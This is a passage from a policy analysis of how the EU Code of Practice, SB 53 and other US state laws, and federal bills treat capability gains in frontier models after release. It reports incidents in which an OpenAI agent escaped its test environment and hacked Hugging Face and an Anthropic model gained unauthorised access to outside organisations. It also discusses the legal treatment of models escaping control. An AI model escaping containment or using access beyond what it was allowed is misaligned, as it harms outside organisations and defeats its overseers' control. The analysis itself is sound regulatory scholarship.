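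Small changes are harder to deal with. Suppose that after the release in January, the company had made five minor improvements to Tern, each raising the score by 2 points. None would look material by itself, but together they would have raised the score to 45, which leaves no room below 50 once the company adds 5 points for uncertainty. The company would notice this in time if it compared each version with the original justification, but it might not if it compared each version only with the previous one. The Code does not explicitly specify which comparison to make.

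In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena argues that providers make important decisions about what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices to make them visible without telling companies how to decide. For Tern, this might mean publishing how many points of gain the company considers material. The Model Report already contains some of this information, but the public sees only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

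The duty to update also depends on the developer noticing that something has changed. A company that monitors badly will notice fewer reasons to reassess its models. Poor monitoring would breach the monitoring requirement in Measure 3.5, but an outsider would find the breach difficult to prove. In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Centre for the Governance of AI found limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings, both before and after deployment. It also found that companies pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes than to ordinary releases, which is a significant gap because users in these programmes may get versions with fewer safeguards.

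A business that builds on a model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and the Commission's scientific panel can send the office an alert. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission announced a secure channel for whistleblowers. That channel would help most when staff at the developer know that a model has improved and think their managers are ignoring it.

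The AI Office could look for changes itself if it had enough people. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier developments and working out what they meant for its work. They asked for a foresight unit and for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. A year later the safety unit had 38 people, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the whole Office in the 2027 budget. The Office has made some progress on foresight. In November it presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory body, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

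### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a company can do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, and the company must know it well and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. The company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And the company must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

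A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators, either before release or during monitoring. If it qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, it doesn't need the six-monthly update either. These exemptions are sensible for a company that sells several smaller versions of its best model, because evaluators are scarce and testing every version in full would use up their time. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5.

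The comparison is less reliable for later gains. Suppose that two models both score 35 with a modest token budget, but with ten times as many tokens the reference model reaches 38 and the new model 46. The models would look equal on the light benchmarks, although the new one would come much closer to the threshold of 50 if a user paid for more tokens. This could easily happen if the new model belongs to a later generation, since newer models have tended to gain more from inference compute. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty in the comparison, but it would be better to compare the two models at several budgets and with more than one scaffold.

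A model that came onto the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference model, even if it did not go through the Code's full assessment. This risk is limited because those models are now fairly weak compared with frontier models, and a new model that scores no higher than one of them is unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

If a reference model loses its status, for instance because a new scaffold makes its risk unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it had skipped for the model that relied on it. The scaffold might well work on that model too, so six months is a long time to leave it without a full assessment. The general duty to update the Model Report could require the company to act sooner, but again only if the company sees a reason to.

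### Open weights, older models and companies that did not sign

The Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, which their providers must assess and monitor like any other model with systemic risk. When an outsider retrains a downloaded copy, the retraining is not part of the lifecycle the original provider must assess, because the outsider is not acting on the provider's behalf. The outsider usually does not become a provider, since few modifications exceed the threshold of a third of the original training compute.

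The original provider may still have to update its Model Report if it learns that modified copies are much more capable. But the Code's strongest measures, which are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, do little about downloaded copies. Limiting the risk from those copies therefore depends almost entirely on the safety margin set before release and on staged access, which the Code mentions as a possible safeguard and Z.AI used for GLM-5.3.

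Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission says this later deadline applies throughout their lifecycle. An update built on the same pretraining run counts as the same model, so the later deadline appears to postpone the duty to reassess an older model even if its developer substantially improves it in 2026.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Soares reports that Meta has not, and that X signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains all the rules on reassessment, so X has accepted them.

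Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it can choose another adequate way to do so. The Commission expects companies in this position to explain their measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It also warns that they may get more requests for information, including about changes to their models over time. The Commission is likely to judge their measures mainly against the Code, but the Code's six-month schedule and two-day deadline for incidents do not bind a company that never agreed to them. A dispute would depend on the Act's wording, which is much more general.

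### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce risks or take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help site, that it prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

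According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

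Some of the questions dealt with what happens after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how laboratories monitor the use of their models once the public has access (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access laboratories give outside evaluators and how they protect their models from theft. A company that does not reply can get a second request, and then a fine.

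The requests followed several security incidents during the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported.

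In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two cases as the first test of the new powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, so they may have been part of the first round.

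Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as starting with pretraining, and says providers have to manage its risks from then on. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a court read this exception broadly, the lifecycle duty could begin much later than the Commission says, but providers would still have to reassess a model after release.

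By early December the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider, recalled a model or ordered a company to repeat a risk assessment. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics have already complained about the pace and resources of enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

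### Changes to the Act and the Code

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the EU's AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the law was still being negotiated that the delay does not directly affect the EU AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models. A company that builds a high-risk product on a model therefore has more time to comply, but the model's provider must already reassess it.

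The Commission does not appear to have amended the Code since July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. So far the Commission has issued guidance instead. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk. One way to meet the Code's requirements is to put an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive would have less reason than a head of product to decide that a new tool was not a material change.

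## US state laws and the "substantially modified" model

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a scaffold that someone else publishes can oblige a developer to reassess a model it released months ago. US state laws on the largest models contain no comparable duty. California, New York and Illinois require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but none of them defines that phrase, and large developers write their own test for it. If an outsider makes the change and the developer releases nothing new, no report is due.

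### What California requires at release

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

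Most of the report is basic information, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with the same information also meets the requirement. A smaller developer does not have to publish anything about what the model can do.

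The law lets each large developer define "substantially modified" in the framework it must publish on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so the phrase has no definition for them.

### Would a new tool, scaffold or token budget count?

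The act's other definitions give conflicting clues. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. A chatbot with a web browser fits that definition at least as well as a file of weights does, so a developer that adds a browser has arguably modified the model.

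Other parts of the act treat the model as separate from the software around it. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The rule for counting compute mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and both named examples are forms of training. This narrower reading seems to fit the text better. Under it, substantial retraining would count, but a new tool would count only if the developer's framework included it.

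A model with a larger token budget is even harder to call "substantially modified", because it is the same model run for longer. A developer that offered customers a much larger budget would probably not have to issue a new report under California law, even though AISI's tests showed how much more tokens can improve a model's hacking ability.

When an outsider builds a scaffold, the definition of "substantially modified" hardly matters, because the duty arises when the frontier developer deploys something, and the developer has deployed nothing new.

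In the EU example, the hacking score of the hypothetical model Tern rose from 35 to 39 when the company added a debugger in April, and to 47 when a university group published a scaffold in June. If the company were a large frontier developer in California, it would publish a report in January. It could launch the debugger in April without a new report if its own framework counted only retraining as a substantial modification. The June scaffold would require no report, although it added twice as many points as the debugger.

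Even when a change counts as a substantial modification, the act does not directly require new tests. In the new report, the developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its framework, and it can rely on an older assessment if the framework allows that.

### Duties that do not depend on a release

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material modification to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act doesn't define "material modification" either. The yearly review covers the company's procedures, so a company can complete it without retesting any model.

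Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. This duty is the closest the act comes to regular reassessment. If staff build a scaffold that makes an existing model much better at hacking, the developer could report it in the next summary. But the summaries are confidential and do not cover what customers do with the model.

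All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A gain in capability does not count as an incident, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The EU's Code, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting the theft itself.

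The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The last condition matters for capability gains after release because more inference compute has helped most with hacking. An attack by an agent working alone could meet the definition, but the same attack apparently would not if a criminal directed every step with a model's help, even if it caused billions of dollars of damage.

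A frontier developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A company that learned of a powerful new scaffold but kept telling the public that its model could not help build a weapon might break this rule. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that never looked for new scaffolds would be unlikely to break it.

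California reviews some of the law's definitions every year. The California Department of Technology collected public comments until 1 June 2026 and must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified". The department must also consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour training compute over any measure that depends on how people later use a model.

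### What SB 1047 would have done

California's legislature had tried a more direct approach in 2024 with SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. A spring draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined a "posttraining modification" as a change, by any means, to a model's capabilities after training. Its examples included more training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and integration with other software. In the notation used earlier, the definition covered changes to *s* as well as *w*.

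The definition mattered because the draft offered developers an exemption from most of its duties. To qualify, a developer had to rule out that its model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and possible posttraining modifications. This is close to the condition *C*₀ + *g* + *u* < *T*, since the draft required developers to account for the expected later gain *g*.

The draft also made the original developer responsible for derivatives, which included modified copies of a model and combinations of a model with other software. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not control what other people did with a downloaded model.

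The California Legislature amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) ten times between March and August. The version that both houses passed divided responsibility according to how much a model was changed. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Copies with less fine-tuning and copies combined with other software would have remained derivatives of the original.

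The bill would have barred the original developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer would also have had to explain how its tests dealt with posttraining modifications, and re-evaluate its safeguards every year. It would therefore have had to consider other people's scaffolds before release, as it does under the EU's Code. The bill was weaker on scaffolds that appeared after release, because a yearly review could miss one for many months.

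Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed at the largest models could create a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, which called the bill "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047.

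According to the analysis, SB 53 relies on transparency and sets no particular standards for companies' safety plans. This largely explains why it dropped SB 1047's definition of posttraining modification and its rules on derivatives. SB 1047 prohibited some releases, so it had to specify which later changes a developer should consider and who was responsible for them. SB 53 prohibits no release on grounds of risk. It only needs a way to tell when a published report is out of date, and "substantially modified" is a loose test for that.

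Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 again before passing it. According to a September analysis by the California State Assembly, the last amendments limited the frameworks to large developers and restricted some categories of critical incident to those that cause harm. In the act's opening findings, lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that models from such companies might need further legislation in future. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found a similar pattern in other states. The most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

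### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Lawmakers adopted the new version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new version copies its framework requirements from California's law and adds a transparency report that also mirrors California's. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois requires outside audits.

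| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a public report | New or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for that report | By the time of deployment | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred |
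| Periodic duties of large developers | Yearly framework review; summaries of internal-use risk every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Changes by outsiders | No specific rule | No specific rule, but a developer may argue that somebody else caused the harm | No specific rule |

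The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules. The office could use this power to define "substantially modified", and it may also consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028, it will publish a yearly report recommending updates to any part of the act. California's review covers only three definitions, so New York may well be the first state to say officially whether a new tool counts as a substantial modification.

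In Illinois, large developers must publish frameworks and hire auditors from 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate start date for the transparency report, so developers must apparently report substantial modifications throughout 2027, before Illinois requires them to explain what they mean by the term. However, large developers will already have a framework for California.

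The company must give its auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it published. The auditors could compare a list of the year's product changes with the company's own test for a substantial modification, and see whether the company failed to file a required report. But they check compliance, so a company with a very narrow test could pass the audit by applying it correctly.

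### Changes that outsiders make

All three laws are unclear about models that someone else has changed after the developer released them. A developer must report critical incidents involving "its frontier models". If a criminal retrains a downloaded copy and causes a disaster with it, the developer could argue that the copy is no longer its model. The state could reply that most of the weights and abilities came from the developer.

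New York's governor seems to have seen the problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor announced an agreement with the legislature on several points, including that a developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. That would have implied that developers must report such incidents. The 2026 amendment contains no such clause. It only preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

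The person who makes the change usually has no duties under these laws. California treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The compute count includes the "original training run", so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model could arguably inherit its total, but the requirement that the company itself used the compute makes this unlikely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only host a model or build applications on it are not frontier developers. The builder of a new hacking scaffold would therefore have nothing to report, and neither would the model's developer.

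### Should the law define the term?

Legislatures have good reasons to leave "substantially modified" undefined. If California had written a definition around fine-tuning in 2023, it would not have covered the later gains from long reasoning and large token budgets. SB 1047's phrase "by any means" avoids this problem, but if it triggered reports, a company could have to file one every time it added a calendar tool. A developer knows its own products and can revise its own test for what counts as substantial faster than a legislature can amend a law.

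Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law gives companies flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Letting a company decide which changes require a new report works less well when the company can be fined for breaking its own rule, because the fine gives it a reason to keep the rule vague. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. Authorities can check whether a company kept a promise to issue a new report whenever a model's hacking score rises by five points, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to issue one after "significant changes".

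Violations are also difficult for outsiders to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audits should help from 2028.

A definition could also compare capabilities instead of listing kinds of change. Illinois's *SB3444*, a separate bill from the one that became law, would have waived some duties if a developer did not reasonably foresee any "material difference" in capabilities or risks between a model and one it had already evaluated. This kind of test applies equally to a retrained model and a model with a new debugger. It would still depend on the developer's judgement, but outside testers could check whether there was a material difference.

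### How developers have read the law in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is the company's framework under SB 53, but it never uses the phrase "substantially modified". It commits OpenAI to updating its reports on released models in certain cases, such as after further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk has changed. Readers can only guess from this how OpenAI would interpret California's trigger.

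In the same document, OpenAI treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI therefore accepts the main reason for retesting released models, but it does not commit to retesting them for California at any fixed time.

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI similarly separates its legal framework from its Preparedness Framework. This separation lets companies experiment with stricter voluntary rules without risking a fine, but the state may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require developers to update a model's system card if they substantially modified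 the model, but the proposal also leaves "substantially modified" undefined.

The best-known dispute under SB 53 so far concerned safeguards at release. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" category for cybersecurity. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing it without safeguards that the group said OpenAI's own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

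California does not appear to have taken public enforcement action over the release by early December. The argument was about what OpenAI's wording meant, and a dispute over a "substantially modified" model would probably also depend on how the wording is interpreted.

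## US federal testing and proposals to license releases

California's law relies on published reports and does not let officials stop a release because of its risks. The federal government tests new models under agreements with their developers, and by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let it block dangerous models. The bills focus on the decision to release a model, and it is much less clear what would happen if people later found ways to get more capability from an approved model.

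### Testing at the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed it in 2025 out of the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, covering major new models before and after public release. Developers also supply versions without safeguards.

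Government testers from CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT agent after its launch, so federal testing can be useful well after a release. But under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides what to do about the findings, and the testers need its cooperation to get a version of the model without safeguards.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for a later secretary to close CAISI, but would not by itself require developers to hand over their models.

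### Is federal approval already required?

In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove models safe before release, and compared this to drug approval. About a month later, President Trump signed a weaker order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

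Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, 4 December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach.

These descriptions are compatible if one separates law from practice. When review is voluntary, a company can legally release its model without it. The company may still be unwilling to defy officials, for instance because it sells to the government or expects them to write the next rules. Transformer appears to be describing this informal approval. Its description is a judgement about how the administration behaves and doesn't show that the June order created a licence.

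Once a model is on sale, officials who rely on persuasion can raise a concern without waiting for a legal trigger, for example when somebody publishes a better scaffold. But an informal approval has no expiry date and no published conditions, so outsiders cannot tell which version officials accepted or what would make them change their minds.

President Trump announced a White House task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

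An auditor with a continuing contract could keep examining a model after a review tied to its launch would have ended. How much this helps will depend on whether auditors must re-examine models already in use, and with which scaffolds and token budgets. An auditor who only checked that a company had followed its own policy could miss changes that the policy does not cover.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on another proposal, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would give officials earlier notice of the next generation of models, but little information about what customers do with the current one.

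### Three bills in Congress

The oldest of the three bills began as a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would have required large developers to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and to undergo audits by "independent verification organisations", private bodies licensed by CAISI. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

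Obernolte introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the details of this July version. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would owe transparency and incident reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, two groups would owe more:

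- "large" developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit
- "very large" developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, would in addition have to retain a verification organisation for ongoing assessment.

The top group contains about five companies, by the post's estimate. Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, though the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

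Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three with a full licensing regime, which would require advanced models to get approval before release. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill also includes incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*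 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Each advanced model before release | No general licence, but each model must meet federal standards | Nothing; duties depend mainly on the company's size |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
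| What clearly brings a new check | Release of a new model | Internal or external deployment of a model | Yearly audits and ongoing assessment for the biggest companies (July version) |
| Checks after release | Depend on the terms of the approval | Possible through the evaluators; incident reports | Ongoing assessment for "very large" developers (July version) |
| Power to stop a model | Government can refuse or block it | Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order | Government can block dangerous models |

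None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still have to decide when it had "substantially modified" a model under California's rules. Congress is unlikely to pass the bills in the month left before its current term ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and the details may change.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, together with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. A duty of care could continue after release, because a developer that learns of a dangerous new use and does nothing may be failing to take reasonable care.

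Anthropic circulated a much narrower draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

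### A better scaffold for an approved model

Suppose that Tern, the hypothetical model from the European example, belongs to a very large US developer, and that officials or auditors accepted it in April with a hacking score of 39. On 10 June the university group's scaffold raises the score to 47, which is too close to the danger threshold of 50 to allow for uncertainty.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer needed approval to release Tern, but it releases nothing in June. Unless the approval came with conditions about later gains, it would apparently remain valid. The government could try to use its power against dangerous models, but officials would first have to learn about the scaffold and show that Tern had become dangerous. Tern's score of 47 is still below 50, and a power aimed at dangerous models may not cover the loss of the margin that justified the approval.

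Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would already have access to Tern, so they could run the new scaffold within days of hearing about it. But like Anthropic's embedded evaluators, they would have no special way of hearing about it.

If they confirmed the score of 47, the emergency power might not apply. Jacobs describes it as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and Tern's developer could reasonably say that the measured score was below the threshold. The ordinary safety standards would then have to cover the case, for example by requiring a deployed model to keep its safety margin, and whether they did would depend on how CAISI wrote them.

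The bill's timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues say that the emergency orders would be available almost immediately but that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028. If someone published a scaffold in June 2027, the government could use little besides the emergency orders.

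The draft also lets CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing frontier models. A developer can obey such a limit by training more slowly, but it cannot control how fast outsiders improve their scaffolds. The bill's liability rules may not help either, because they cover unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. If a criminal used Tern and the scaffold to break into a bank, the model would be doing what the criminal intended.

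The FRONTIER Act does not require approval before a model's release, so there is no approval to reopen if the model's capabilities grow afterwards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which describes the July version, defines a frontier model by the computing operations used to train it, including those used in later substantial modifications. Building a scaffold, or software that extends what a model can do, adds no training operations, so it would not make the builder a frontier developer.

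A verification organisation would still continually assess Tern's developer. The June draft required these organisations to monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. With reports due on 1 June and 1 December, CAISI might not read about the scaffold for almost six months, unless the organisation raised it earlier. A developer classed only as "large" would have a yearly audit, so the delay could be close to a year. A smaller developer would only have to submit its reports, and possibly nobody would look at the model again until it was involved in an incident.

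Because there are no binding federal standards, a high score would not in itself break a federal limit. If the assessors found a problem, officials would have to either persuade the developer to act or use their own power to block the model.

Anthropic's draft has one advantage in this case because it covers a model's use as well as its release. But its threshold is much higher, and outside evaluators would examine models only periodically. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. If the last assessment ended in May, publishing the scaffold in June would not start a new 72-hour reporting period.

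A duty to re-examine released models regularly, as in the July FRONTIER Act, could therefore do more to catch the scaffold than the power to refuse releases, so the bill with the strictest control over releases is not necessarily the one most likely to catch it. An ideal law would include both the duty and the power.

### The case for a licence

Supporters of mandatory approval want developers to have to show that a model is safe enough before they release it, so that uncertainty counts against release. Where no licence is required, officials who think a model is dangerous need a legal reason to stop it, and they often have less information about it than its developer does.

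Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for vetting of this kind through CAISI or private verification organisations. CAISI would let safer models through and hold back those with unacceptably high risks. Supporters can also point to the original reasons for acting at release, which are that few companies train such models and nobody can recall published weights.

Much of the wider support is for government standards and compulsory audits rather than for a licence. In September a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter, published by ARI (2026), that the government, not AI companies, should set enforceable safety standards. The groups cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They called for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

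Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) likewise points to Congress's failure to regulate social media. Before introducing the MONITOR Act, Schiff praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said only legislation could make all companies accept them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify.

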